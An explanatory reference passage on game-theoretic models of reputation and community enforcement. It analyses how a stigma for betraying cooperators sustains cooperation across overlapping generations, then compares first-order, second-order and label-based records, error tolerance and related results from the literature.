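A strategic person values a clear record only because it makes it possible to exploit the next young partner. Everyone of this kind who cooperates when young defects when old. In the numerical example, the stigma changes the outcomes of meetings as follows:

| Share of all meetings | Without a record | With the stigma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 16% | 25.8% |
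| The young person exploits the old one | 24% | 14.2% |
| The old person exploits the young one | 24% | 29.5% |
| Both defect | 36% | 30.5% |

Mutual cooperation becomes more common, and the honest old are betrayed far less often. But the young are betrayed more often, because strategic young people who used to defect now trust old partners who may cheat them. When the young cooperate, their partners exploit them more than half the time. The 55 per cent cooperation rate covers only the young, so it overstates how well people treat each other. Among the old, 40 per cent cooperate with or without the stigma, and all of them are honest.

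Strategic young people accept this risk because they compare average payoffs. Li and Lukyanov also consider extremely cautious people, who judge each action by its worst possible result. At worst, such a person loses ℓ by cooperating with a partner who defects, or gets nothing now by defecting. The record stays clear in both cases, so defecting is better whenever ℓ is above zero, and strategic cooperation disappears. The mechanism therefore needs people who have a reasonable idea of how many others are honest and are willing to bet on it. That may be realistic in a small trade with a settled reputation, but less so among strangers who have just arrived in a new market.

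The model also assumes that every betrayal enters the record automatically. In practice somebody usually has to report it, and victims may have reasons to keep quiet. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who meet repeatedly in pairs and choose how much effort to put into each partnership. If Ann cheats Bob and he tells Carol, both will shun Ann forever. Because Ann can then no longer punish either of them, Bob and Carol have less to lose by cheating each other and can sustain only a lower level of effort. If Bob says nothing, Carol will continue to make the higher effort and he can take advantage of her, so he prefers to hide what happened. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism that relies on such reports does no better than each pair enforcing its own cooperation.

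In the one-stigma model, the victim whose betrayal matters is old and has no more meetings, so Bob's motive for silence does not arise. That victim also has nothing to gain from reporting, so a self-interested person would not complain if it took even a little time or trouble. The victims here are honest agents, who might complain on principle, or a trade association might investigate for its own reasons. If neither happened, the young could cheat their elders without getting a stigma, and strategic people would have no reason to cooperate.

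## When the stigma norm is stable, and what more honest people do to it

With b = 1.5 and an honest share of 40 per cent, only one cutoff is self-confirming, at about 0.408. When the temptation payoff is higher, the same population can have several self-confirming cutoffs. Strategic young people may then all cooperate with clear partners or all defect, depending on what they expect of each other, even if payoffs stay the same.

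### One equilibrium or three

In the revised version of their paper, Li and Lukyanov give a simple condition for each of the two extreme outcomes. An equilibrium in which no strategic young person cooperates (x = 0) exists if and only if π is at most 1 − 1/b, which generalizes the limit of one third for b = 1.5. Up to that share, if only honest people reward a clear record, the record is worth no more than the gain from betraying an honest partner (bπ ≤ b − 1).

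Strategic young people all cooperating with clear partners (x = 1) is an equilibrium if and only if π is at least 1/2. The temptation payoff b does not appear in this condition. If everyone cooperates when young, a person with a clear record is certain to meet a cooperator in old age and will get b by exploiting them. Someone who betrays an honest partner gets b now and nothing later, while someone who cooperates gets 1 now and b later, so cooperating is better by exactly 1, however large b is. Someone who cooperates with a strategic partner loses up to 1 and does not help their record. Since nobody has a stigma in this equilibrium, a clear partner is honest with probability π. The person with the largest loss will therefore cooperate if π is at least 1 − π, which means at least 1/2.

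The two conditions can hold together only if b is at least 2. If b is above 2 and π lies strictly between 1/2 and 1 − 1/b, there are exactly three equilibria: the two extremes and one cutoff in between. If b is at most 1.618 (the golden ratio), there is only one equilibrium for any honest share. The two temptation payoffs used so far fall on either side:

| Honest share π | Strategic young who cooperate, b = 1.5 | Strategic young who cooperate, b = 3 |
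|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | None | None |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Some | None |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | All | None, some or all |
| Above 2/3 | All | All |

When b is between 1.618 and 2, a narrow range of honest shares π gives several equilibria. For example, at b = 1.8 and π = 0.44, the cutoff can be 0, about 0.03 or about 0.50.

A high temptation payoff makes expectations more important because b is also the reward for reaching old age with a clear record. With b = 3 and π = 0.6, a clear record is worth 1.8 if only honest young people will cooperate with its owner, and 3 if everyone will. The gain from betraying an honest partner is 2, so betrayal is worthwhile for someone who expects only the honest members of the next generation to cooperate, but not for someone who expects everyone to.

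### Which equilibria last

An equilibrium is a state in which expectations are correct, but people may never reach it. One test is to start from a slightly wrong expectation and see where it leads. Suppose everyone expects the cutoff x. The loss at which a strategic young person is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting is

r(x) = π[1 − b + bq(x)] / [(1 − π)(1 − π + πx)],

where q(x) = π + (1 − π)x is the chance that a clear old person meets cooperation. A result below 0 means that nobody strategic cooperates, and a result above 1 means that all of them do. If people then expect r(x), they will choose a new cutoff, and so on. An equilibrium is stable if this process returns to it after a small error.

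For b = 1.5 and π = 0.4, the formula simplifies to (1 + 9x)/(9 + 6x). If people first expect no strategic cooperation, the cutoff rises through 0.11, 0.21, 0.28 and 0.33 towards 0.408. If they first expect everyone to cooperate, it falls through 0.67, 0.54 and 0.48 towards 0.408. The equilibrium is stable, and people can reach it even if their first guess is badly wrong.

For b = 3 and π = 0.6, the formula becomes (18x − 3)/(4 + 6x), and the equilibrium cutoffs are 0, about 0.239 and 1. Two starting points on either side of the middle one lead to opposite results:

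| | Expectation starts at 0.20 | Expectation starts at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.115 | 0.41 |
| After two steps | 0 | 0.69 |
| After three steps | 0 | 1 |

Full strategic cooperation and no strategic cooperation are both stable here. The cutoff of 0.239 is a tipping cutoff, an unstable equilibrium that separates expectations leading to one outcome from those leading to the other. A population could stay there only if everyone expected exactly that value, so it is a poor prediction of how people will behave.

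In the good stable outcome, all young people cooperate and nobody has a stigma. In the bad one, strategic young people betray every honest partner they meet, so 24 per cent of old people have a stigma. Honest young people, who make up 60 per cent of their generation, cooperate only with the other 76 per cent of the old, so the young cooperate in about 46 per cent of meetings. Without any record, the honest would cooperate with everyone, and the rate would be 60 per cent. When people expect the worst of each other, introducing a stigma therefore reduces cooperation among the young, because it gives honest people a reason to refuse to cooperate with some of the old and deters nobody.

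Strategic people also do worse in the bad outcome. They average 2.52 over their two meetings, while in the good outcome even those with the largest exploitation loss average 3.2. They would all gain if expectations changed, but a young person who cooperates alone cannot make the next generation reward it.

### Whether honesty can backfire

When the temptation payoff is low, adding honest people greatly increases cooperation. With b = 1.5, raising their share from one third to one half increases the share of the young who cooperate with clear partners from 33 per cent to 100 per cent. Honest people cooperate themselves, and they also make a clear record more valuable and clear partners more trustworthy, so strategic people cooperate too.

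Li and Lukyanov argued in an earlier version of the paper, *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (2025), that this could reverse when b is at least 2. (OLG stands for overlapping generations.) For example, they suggested that in a rotating savings club, where members pay into a common fund and take turns withdrawing it, a larger proportion of honest members could sometimes shift collective beliefs and reduce cooperation, especially if defaulting is very profitable.

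The calculation behind this idea is for the middle equilibrium with b = 3. As the honest share rises from 0.55 to 0.60, the cutoff falls from about 0.449 to 0.239, and the share of young people who cooperate with clear partners falls from 75 to 70 per cent. Taken as a prediction, this would mean that five more honest people in every hundred reduce cooperation by five percentage points.

But the middle equilibrium is unstable, so it acts as a tipping cutoff, and lowering it makes full cooperation easier to reach. Suppose people expect 35 per cent of the strategic young to cooperate. If the honest share is 0.55, this is below the cutoff, and strategic cooperation collapses. If the honest share is 0.60, it is above the cutoff, and everyone ends up cooperating. The cutoff falls because a clear record is worth more when there are more honest people, so less strategic cooperation is needed to make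 it worth protecting. The revised paper adopts this interpretation and treats the cutoff as a coordination threshold that falls as the honest share rises.

The formula for r(x) leads to the same conclusion more generally. For any given expectation at which some strategic people would cooperate, a larger honest share raises r(x). Stable cutoffs between 0 and 1 therefore rise as the honest share grows, and tipping cutoffs fall.

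In the earlier version, Li and Lukyanov also argued separately that as the honest share rises, people might come to focus on the equilibrium in which all strategic people defect. Such a switch is possible, but the extra honesty would not cause it. The bad equilibrium exists only while the honest share π is at most 1 − 1/b, so a rise in π, say from 0.55 to 0.60, can eliminate it but never create it. A population that moves from the good equilibrium to the bad one must have had some other reason to change its expectations, such as a scandal or a false rumor about how newcomers behave.

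The versions also differ in what young people believe about a clear partner, since the earlier one put the chance that such a partner is honest at π. The gap between the two cutoffs at b = 1.5 depends on the honest share:

| Honest share π | Cutoff, uncorrected belief | Cutoff, corrected belief | Young who cooperate with clear partners, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.028 | 0.087 | 41% |
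| 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.408 | 64.5% |
| 0.45 | 0.441 | 0.720 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

At b = 3 and π = 0.6, the tipping cutoff is 0.239, but the uncorrected belief would put it at 0.375, so the earlier version made cooperation look harder to establish than it is in the model. The correction barely changes the conditions for the two extremes. If all strategic people cooperate, nobody has a stigma, and the corrected and uncorrected beliefs are the same. If none cooperate, the decision of a person with no exploitation loss depends only on whether bπ exceeds b − 1, not on the chance that the partner is honest.

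### Impatience

So far a payoff in old age has counted as much as one in youth. If it is worth only a fraction δ as much, exploiting someone now is more attractive than waiting to exploit someone later, and b no longer drops out of the condition for full strategic cooperation. The condition becomes

π(1 − b + δb) ≥ 1 − π.

When δ = 1 this is the old requirement that π be at least 1/2. With b = 3, even mild impatience makes a large difference:

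| Discount factor δ | Honest share needed for full strategic cooperation | Tipping cutoff when π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | None, as strategic people always defect |

At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, full cooperation is still a stable equilibrium, but the norm would collapse if people came to expect only 70 per cent of the strategic young to cooperate. With patient people, it would survive until that expectation fell below 24 per cent. A one-in-ten chance of leaving the trade before the second meeting has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. The mechanism therefore suits trades where most juniors stay long enough to become established and where their second meeting comes soon after the first.

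If δ is at most 1 − 1/b, no share of honest people below 100 per cent can make all the strategic young cooperate. This limit on δ is two thirds when b = 3 and one third when b = 1.5. A high temptation payoff does not prevent full cooperation when people are perfectly patient, but it greatly reduces how impatient they can be if the norm is to hold.

### Caution

The extremely cautious people described earlier, who follow the maximin rule, would defect even if 99 per cent of people were honest, because the likelihood of the worst result doesn't matter under that rule.

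Few people are that cautious. Suppose instead that a person gives weight w to the worst result of each action and 1 − w to its average result. When everyone else cooperates, someone with the largest possible loss gains 2π − 1 on average by cooperating but does worse by 1 in the worst case. Full strategic cooperation then requires (1 − w)π to be at least 1/2. With an honest share of 60 per cent, it survives if w is at most one sixth. With 80 per cent, w can be as high as three eighths. Caution therefore raises the honest share required to sustain the norm, but it makes strategic cooperation impossible at every honest share only in the extreme case.

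Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, found a similar limit in a single prisoner's dilemma without records. The players care to some extent about each other's payoffs, but each knows only their own degree of altruism and has to guess the partner's. A player who doubts that guess gives extra weight to less favorable possibilities, so greater doubt makes the partner seem less likely to cooperate. Below a certain level of confidence the player defects, even if the original guess was right and would have justified cooperating. Making people more confident in their guesses may therefore increase cooperation even if no one becomes more trustworthy.

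Hashidate also found that a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can coexist. This happens in that single meeting when the loss from being exploited outweighs the gain from exploiting, but in the stigma model when the gain from exploiting is large, because a clear record gives a player a chance to collect that gain later.

### Different losses and private estimates

Several of the exact thresholds depend on the assumption that every exploitation loss between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For instance, the requirement that half the population be honest follows from a largest loss of 1. If the largest loss is L, full strategic cooperation among patient people requires π to be at least L/(1 + L), which is two thirds when L = 2. If one unpaid bill would ruin a few small firms in a trade, that trade may never achieve full cooperation, although most of its members could still cooperate.

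The guarantee of a single equilibrium at low temptation depends on the same assumption. Suppose again that b = 1.5 and π = 0.4, but that half of the strategic people have a loss of about 0.1 and the other half a loss of about 0.6. If people expect only the first half to cooperate, cooperation is worthwhile for losses up to 0.46, so only that half cooperates. If they expect everyone to cooperate, it is worthwhile for losses up to 0.67, so everyone cooperates. Both outcomes are stable, even though b is below 1.618. When people fall into distinct groups, such as large and small firms, an industry may remain at partial cooperation because each small firm expects the others not to cooperate.

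The model also assumes that everyone knows the share of honest people and knows that everyone else knows it. Lukyanov and Li examined this kind of assumption in their earlier model of a single meeting, where guilt takes the place of a lost record. That model can have three equilibria when both players share a known belief about honesty, but it has a single symmetric equilibrium when each player has a private belief and knows only how such beliefs are distributed. In that equilibrium, a player cooperates if their trust is high enough given how much they would lose by being exploited.

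In the fully solved example, where beliefs and losses are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, private beliefs reduce cooperation when trust is low and increase it when trust is high. A player who privately thinks that the partner is almost certainly honest can ignore what the partner believes. But if low trust is common knowledge, each player knows that the partner is also pessimistic and likely to defect. This favors cooperation, because a strategic player gains less by defecting against such a partner.

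If private beliefs had the same effect on the stigma norm, there might be no tipping cutoff at b = 3, and the honest share alone would determine the outcome. Li and Lukyanov's model doesn't show whether this is true, because everyone in it has the same estimate of π.

### Where expectations come from

The stability test changes two of a young person's expectations together. One is about how the previous generation behaved, which determines how much a clear record reveals about an old partner. The other is about how the next generation will behave, which determines what the young person's own clear record will be worth. In practice the two expectations can differ, and they have opposite effects.

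Suppose, with b = 3 and π = 0.6, that no strategic member of the previous generation cooperated when young. Many of them now have a stigma, so an old partner with a clear record is honest with probability 0.79, compared with 0.60 if all of them had cooperated. If today's young believe that the next generation will reward clear records, all of them will cooperate, and the norm will recover at once. If they believe that no strategic member of the next generation will cooperate, none of them will either, however well the previous generation behaved.

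In Tirole's model of corruption, by contrast, one bad episode can do permanent damage. A temporary rise in the gain from cheating leads everyone then alive to cheat. They then have less reputation to protect, so they continue. Employers do not always discover past cheating and cannot tell newcomers from older agents, so they also distrust people with no known offenses. Newcomers see that honesty earns them little trust and begin to cheat too, so the distrust persists after the original offenders have left. A short crackdown does not reverse this, because restoring trust takes several periods of honest behavior. This does not happen in the stigma model, because every betrayal is recorded and the young are known to be new.

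*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) shows how people might form expectations when they know little about each other's conduct. Acemoglu and Jackson assume that each person chooses one action for life and meets both a predecessor and a successor. Their main model is a coordination game, in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. People get only an unclear signal of what their predecessor did, but everyone can see the actions of a few prominent individuals from the past.

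Suppose that two cooperators gain 1 each, someone who cooperates alone loses 2, and a person's meetings with their predecessor and successor matter equally. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the average chance that the other person cooperates is at least two thirds. Suppose also that one person in ten always cooperates, one in ten never does, and the clearest signal is three times as likely after one action as after the other. If the last prominent person cooperated and others have followed that example, someone who gets the worst possible signal still believes that their predecessor cooperated with probability 0.75. They expect their successor to cooperate with probability 0.9, so the average is 0.825 and they cooperate. If the last prominent person defected and others have followed that example, the best possible signal raises the chance that the predecessor cooperated only to 0.25. Even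 if the successor would cooperate with probability 0.9, the average is 0.575, so the person defects.

Two societies with the same payoffs and the same kinds of people can therefore behave differently for generations because of one well-known act. If the loss from cooperating alone were below about 1.35, a self-interested prominent person who saw encouraging signs could profit by breaking a norm of defection, knowing that later generations would see it and adjust. Acemoglu and Jackson interpret Nelson Mandela's appearance at the 1995 Rugby World Cup this way. He presented the trophy in the South African team's jersey, long a symbol of apartheid, giving black and white South Africans a shared reason to expect more trust from each other.

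## What the record must distinguish, and how it copes with errors

In Li and Lukyanov's model, only defection against a cooperator brings a stigma, so whoever keeps the record has to know what both people in a meeting did. Counting every defection would be simpler, but it would give people who rightly refuse to cooperate with a cheat the same mark as the cheat.

In the two-meeting model, this would soon mark the honest agents too. In the example with b = 1.5 and an honest share of 40 per cent, 41 per cent of strategic young people cooperate with clear partners. If nobody has a mark at first, 36 per cent of old people have one a generation later, and all of them are strategic. Honest members of the next generation refuse on principle to cooperate with these people, so 36 per cent of the honest also reach old age with a mark. If behaviour stayed the same, the share of old people with a mark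 would rise to 58 per cent, then 73 per cent, and eventually approach 100 per cent.

But strategic people would change their behaviour. If a clear record were still worth 0.967, as in the original example, about 97 per cent of them would let a cheat exploit them rather than take a mark for refusing, because refusing saves only the exploitation loss ℓ, which is at most 1 and, for them, below 0.967. Honest people would do almost all the punishing and would lose their own reputations by doing it.

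### Labels, status and standing

One solution is to judge a refusal by the reputation of the person refused. In Kandori's paper on community enforcement, everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. He proved a folk theorem for this case, so a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if it revises the labels systematically. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite used a similar label called status (*Social Norms and Random Matching Games*, 1995). Dal Bó also proved a folk theorem for patient people with a simple local information system (*Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, 2007).

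Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, explain how such labels work. Partners see each other's labels before they act, and their current labels and actions determine their next labels. In the prisoner's dilemma, two labels, good and bad, are enough. Partners cooperate if both have good labels, and otherwise both defect. A person who defects against a partner with a good label gets a bad label, but someone with a good label keeps it after defecting against a partner with a bad one.

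Somebody has to work out the labels, which is difficult because each label depends on earlier ones. Suppose Bob refused to cooperate with Carol. Whether he was justified depends on Carol's label at the time, which depends on how she had treated Dan and on what label Dan had, and so on. Ahn and Suominen point out that a large population would need an institution to keep track of the labels, such as a medieval law judge or a credit bureau.

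Biologists face the same choice in models of indirect reciprocity, where people help those who have helped others. Image scoring judges only what a person did, while standing also depends on whom they did it to. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated natural selection among norms and found that a stricter rule emerged, under which helping a bad person is itself an offense:

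| What a person does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | Reputation improves | Reputation improves | Good reputation |
| Refuses a good person | Reputation worsens | Reputation worsens | Bad reputation |
| Helps a bad person | Reputation improves | No improvement | Bad reputation |
| Refuses a bad person | Reputation worsens | No harm | Good reputation |

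The main weakness of image scoring, shown in the last row, is that people who punish damage their own image. Standing and stern-judging avoid this but need the same long chain of information as Kandori's labels. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, argue that many groups are unlikely to have this information unless they keep central records or can physically mark people in bad standing. Sebastián Michel-Mata, a doctoral student at Princeton, similarly said in Penn Today that in current theory, reputations work only in societies with complex norms and public institutions that can enforce agreement, and that such societies are the exception.

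### First-order and second-order records

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, asked how much of this information a community needs. In their model, members of an infinite population meet in random pairs, the survival probability γ is constant, and newcomers replace those who leave. There is no common starting date. The population is in a steady state, so the share of people with each record stays constant even though individual records change. People therefore learn nothing useful about the population from their own past meetings and need to consider only their own record and their partner's.

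The model allows for three kinds of record:

| Kind of record | What can change a person's record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The person's own action | Seller ratings on eBay |
| Second-order | The person's own action and the partner's action | The stigma in the two-meeting model |
| Interdependent | Both actions and the partner's record | Kandori's labels |

On Airbnb, users can look up the feedback that their partner left about earlier partners, which gives them a form of second-order information.

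Clark and colleagues proved a folk theorem for second-order records. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gives a strict equilibrium in which almost everyone cooperates almost all the time, provided that lives are long enough and errors rare enough. As with labels, two people with clear records cooperate, and if either has a mark, both defect. But people can now judge a refusal to cooperate without knowing the partner's record, because the partner's action reveals it. Clear partners cooperate with clear people and marked partners defect, so a person who defected was punishing if the partner also defected and cheating if the partner cooperated.

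The general version of the rule marks a clear person after any outcome other than mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Taken literally, this would also mark the victim of a betrayal, because a second-order record does not show whether the defector they cooperated with was clear or marked. This part of the rule is unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma, since people already do better by defecting against a defector.

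A second-order record works only if both partners choose before seeing what the other does. If a marked person can visibly cooperate first, for instance by paying in advance, a partner who then refuses to cooperate will appear to have cheated a cooperator. The partner therefore cooperates, and the marked person goes unpunished. Clark and colleagues show that when people can act early, neither first-order nor second-order records can support cooperation in a strict equilibrium. Interdependent records can, because they show that the person who paid in advance already had a mark.

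Second-order information may also be harder to collect. People who report only on their partner's conduct have no reason to lie, because the report does not affect their own record. But someone who defected has a reason to claim that their partner did too, if that would excuse them.

### How one error spreads

The choice of record matters a great deal even when errors are rare. Suppose that people survive to the next meeting with probability γ = 0.8, that a single mark excludes them from cooperation for life, and that 2 per cent of acts of cooperation are recorded as defections. The following calculation assumes that everyone follows the rule and tracks only their records. It does not show that following the rule is an equilibrium, which depends on the payoffs.

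Let μ be the share of people with a clear record. Newcomers make up 20 per cent of the population, and all of them are clear. If every defection counts, a clear person stays clear only by surviving (0.8), meeting a clear partner (μ) and avoiding an error (0.98). The clear share therefore solves

μ = 0.2 + 0.784μ²,

which gives about 25 per cent. Clark and colleagues report the same value in their 2019 paper.

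If only defection against a cooperator counts, refusing a marked partner does no harm, and a clear person gets a mark only through an error in a meeting with another clear person. The equation becomes

μ = 0.2 + 0.8μ(1 − 0.02μ),

and the clear share is about 93 per cent. Both people cooperate in 87 per cent of meetings, compared with 6 per cent when every defection counts. In that case, four out of five clear people are newcomers who have not yet met anyone.

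Errors start this collapse, but most of the marks go to people who punish. If everyone starts with a clear record and every defection counts, 79 per cent are still clear after five rounds of meetings and only 30 per cent after ten. With an error rate of one in a million, the clear share would still fall to about 25 per cent, but more slowly.

Mistaken stigmas can also spread in the two-meeting model. An honest old person marked in error still cooperates with the young, so a young person who refuses to cooperate with them has defected against a cooperator and gets a stigma too. If 60 per cent of people are honest, and all the young cooperate with unmarked partners and refuse marked ones, an error rate of 2 per cent would leave about 4.8 per cent of old people with a stigma. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem because marked people also defect, so refusing to cooperate with them never looks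 like cheating.

Long lives cause another problem if marks are permanent. Even when only defection against a cooperator counts, the share of people with a clear record falls from 93 per cent at γ = 0.8 to 50 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 20 per cent at γ = 0.999, because people who live longer are more likely to suffer an error at some point. Clark and colleagues solve this in their proof by dividing each life into separate threads. With γ = 0.999 and 223 threads, for example, people would consider only what a partner did 223 meetings ago, 446 meetings ago and so on. An error would then damage a person's reputation in only one thread, and the clear share would return to 93 per cent. Real communities are unlikely to keep such records, and letting marks expire is a more natural remedy.

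### When the record shows only a person's own actions

Ratings and credit histories often show what people did but not what was done to them. Whether such a first-order record can support cooperation depends on the payoffs. In the example with a clear share of 25 per cent, so few partners cooperate that avoiding a mark is worth only about 0.24 in future payoffs. People will therefore cooperate with a clear partner only if the gain from cheating, g, is less than 0.24. They will refuse to cooperate with a marked partner only if the exploitation loss, ℓ, is more than 0.24, since otherwise they would rather accept the loss and keep a clear record.

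A recorded defection reduces a player's future payoff by the same amount whether the player cheated a cooperator or punished a defector, because the record doesn't show who the partner was. This reduction has to be larger than g to deter cheating and smaller than ℓ to make people willing to punish, which is possible only if g is smaller than ℓ. Clark and colleagues proved that with first-order records and g at least as large as ℓ, everyone always defects in the only strict equilibrium. In that case, anyone willing to cooperate with a cooperator would also be willing to cooperate with a defector. People would therefore treat all partners alike, so a good record would bring no benefit and nobody would give up anything to protect one.

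With the payoffs in the first table of this reference, g is 2 and ℓ is 0.5, so a first-order record cannot support cooperation in a strict equilibrium, however patient people are and however accurate the record is. The same is true in the simple gift-giving games that biologists often use, in which each person can give something up to benefit the other. A gift requires the same sacrifice whatever the partner does, so g and ℓ are equal.

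A first-order record is more likely to sustain cooperation when cooperating alone is especially harmful to the cooperator. Animals that mob a predator, for example, are much safer if others join in. A punishment that nobody would be tempted to use on a cooperator, such as leaving the relationship, would also avoid the problem.

### Coordination-proofness

Even if g is less than ℓ, some equilibria are implausible because they require two people to punish each other when both would rather cooperate. Clark and colleagues exclude these by requiring equilibria to be coordination-proof. Suppose two partners could both cooperate or both defect, and in either case neither would gain by changing their own action alone, given the effects on their records. If both would be better off cooperating, a coordination-proof equilibrium cannot require them to defect.

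In a strict, coordination-proof equilibrium with first-order records, people behave in one of three ways, depending on their own record. Defectors always defect, and supercooperators always cooperate, even with defectors. Preciprocators do whatever they expect their partner to do, and two of them always cooperate with each other.

If the record is subject to errors and g is less than ℓ, cooperation is possible only if g is below 1 or ℓ is above g + g². When either condition holds, almost everyone can cooperate if lives are long and errors are rare. The results for some examples are:

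| Situation | g | ℓ | Can a first-order record support cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up 1 so that the partner gets 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No, because g is not below ℓ |
| Two sellers charge 10 each, and either could cut the price to 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes, because g is below 1 |
| Two sellers charge 10 each, and either could cut the price to 8 | 3 | 4 | No, because ℓ would have to be above 12 |
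| Driving off a predator (illustrative payoffs) | 1.5 | 4 | Yes, because ℓ is above 3.75 |

The sellers split the market if they charge the same price, and otherwise the cheaper one gets every customer. Cooperation means keeping prices high, which is good for the sellers but not for their customers.

To see why g = 1 is a threshold, suppose there are no supercooperators, and let μ be the share of people who are not defectors. A newcomer gets μ per meeting at first but averages only μ² over a lifetime, because marks eventually turn people into defectors. Marks therefore reduce the newcomer's average payoff by μ(1 − μ). Refusing defectors gives the newcomer a mark in at least a share 1 − μ of meetings, so dividing the loss by this share shows that each mark takes away at most μ. That loss must exceed g to deter cheating, and μ cannot exceed 1, so g must be below 1.

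If g is 1 or more, some people have to be supercooperators. But there cannot be too many, because someone who defects for life gets 1 + g from each supercooperator they meet. If S is the share of supercooperators, S(1 + g) must be less than 1, or newcomers would choose to defect for life. If P is the share of preciprocators, deterring people with the best records requires

P + S(ℓ − g) > g.

In the most favorable case, S is close to 1/(1 + g) and everyone else is a preciprocator. The left side is then close to ℓ/(1 + g), which exceeds g only if ℓ is greater than g + g².

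Supercooperators, who cooperate even with cheats, can help to sustain a norm. In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct for this case, people begin as defectors, become preciprocators after a certain number of recorded defections, and become supercooperators when they are one mark away from permanent exclusion. They then have so much to lose that they would rather let a cheat exploit them than risk another mark. They therefore stay in the cooperating population for longer, and fewer people become permanent defectors. Because preciprocators then meet fewer defectors, they collect marks more slowly, so there are more of them too.

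This proves that cooperation is possible with these payoffs, but the norm is unlikely to describe a real community because it requires newcomers to begin by defecting. The norm for g below 1 is easier to imagine, since a mark leads to exclusion, although it also requires the separate threads.

### Tolerating several marks

A simpler way to cope with errors is to exclude people only after several recorded defections. In 2019, Clark and colleagues studied the rule that two people cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections and otherwise defect. The record is just a count of past defections, including justified ones.

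With γ = 0.8 and an error rate of 2 per cent, one extra chance makes a large difference. The cooperating share rises from 25 per cent with K = 1 to either 65 or 99 per cent with K = 2, depending on how many people have clear records to begin with. (There is also a steady state in between, at 92 per cent.) Clark and colleagues' formulas show which of these outcomes people would have an incentive to maintain:

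| Marks that lead to exclusion, K | People not excluded | Newcomers are better off not cheating if g is below | People one mark from exclusion will punish if ℓ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2, lower steady state | 64.7% | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 2, higher steady state | 98.6% | 0.41 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 99.96% | 0.02 | 3.62 |

If g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5, only the lower steady state with K = 2 is an equilibrium. When K is too low, the rule excludes so many people that a good record is hardly worth protecting. When K is too high, newcomers lose almost nothing by cheating, because they are unlikely ever to reach the limit.

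The right limit grows with the length of people's lives. If γ = 0.99, people expect to have 100 meetings, and K must be about 38 to keep 70 per cent of them in the cooperating group. The limit has to be this high because people who refuse the other 30 per cent can collect 30 marks in 100 meetings without ever cheating.

When lives are long and errors rare, such a rule can support cooperation if

g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ),

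and the largest possible share of cooperators is ℓ/(1 + ℓ). For g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5, this share is 0.714, so both people cooperate in about 51 per cent of meetings.

The limit on cooperation comes from people who are one mark away from exclusion. They can expect to meet μ/(1 − μ) cooperators before they next meet an excluded person, and they get 1 from each. If they refuse the excluded person, they lose this future payoff, and if they cooperate, they lose ℓ. They will refuse only if μ/(1 − μ) is less than ℓ, or equivalently, if μ is less than ℓ/(1 + ℓ). If more people cooperated, a good record would become so valuable that people would cooperate with cheats to keep it. The condition on g follows because, as before, a mark can lower a newcomer's payoff by at most μ.

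In the 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues proved that no other rule that permanently excludes people from all cooperation can do better in this limit. Rules with separate threads can do better, because someone excluded from one thread can still cooperate in the others. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5, these rules can get almost everyone to cooperate, but people have to know how many defections there were and when each one happened.

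### When honest dealings often fail

These results mostly concern rare errors, but a business deal can often fail even if both partners do their best. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2023) assumes that a meeting succeeds with probability p if both people cooperate and always fails if either defects. Later partners see only a person's successes and failures, so they cannot tell who caused a failure.

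Excluding people after every failure would be too harsh, so the best rule does so only with some small probability. With γ = 0.9, g = 0.2 and p = 0.95, it is enough for about one failure in 42 to lead to exclusion. The average payoff under the best coordination-proof rule, as a share of what people would get if everyone always cooperated, is:

| Chance that cooperation succeeds, p | g = 0.2 | g = 0.5 |
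|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 87% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 58% | 0% |

These figures assume that lives are long enough. When g is above 1, no such rule can sustain cooperation, however reliable honest dealings are. A community that cannot assign blame can therefore sustain cooperation only if the temptation to cheat is small, and it must be even smaller if accidents are frequent.

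### Indifferent punishers

*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) shows that first-order records can support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. Its players live forever and see everything their partner has done, but not what others did to that partner.

According to Celiktemur's (2011) notes on the paper, in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, Takahashi first considered permanent exclusion after one defection. This is a strict equilibrium only if the discount factor δ is between g/(1 + g) and ℓ/(1 + ℓ), or between 0.33 and 0.71 when g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5. People can therefore be too patient for the norm to work. At δ = 0.9, a clear record is worth 9, so they would rather cooperate with a cheat and lose 2.5 than damage their record by refusing. Dividing the game into threads solves this problem only if g is less than ℓ.

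For other payoffs, Takahashi used an equilibrium in which people are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Each person's past determines the probability that the next partner will cooperate. With g = ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the next partner is certain to cooperate with someone who has a perfect history, but after one defection the probability falls to 94 per cent. This reduction exactly cancels the gain from defecting.

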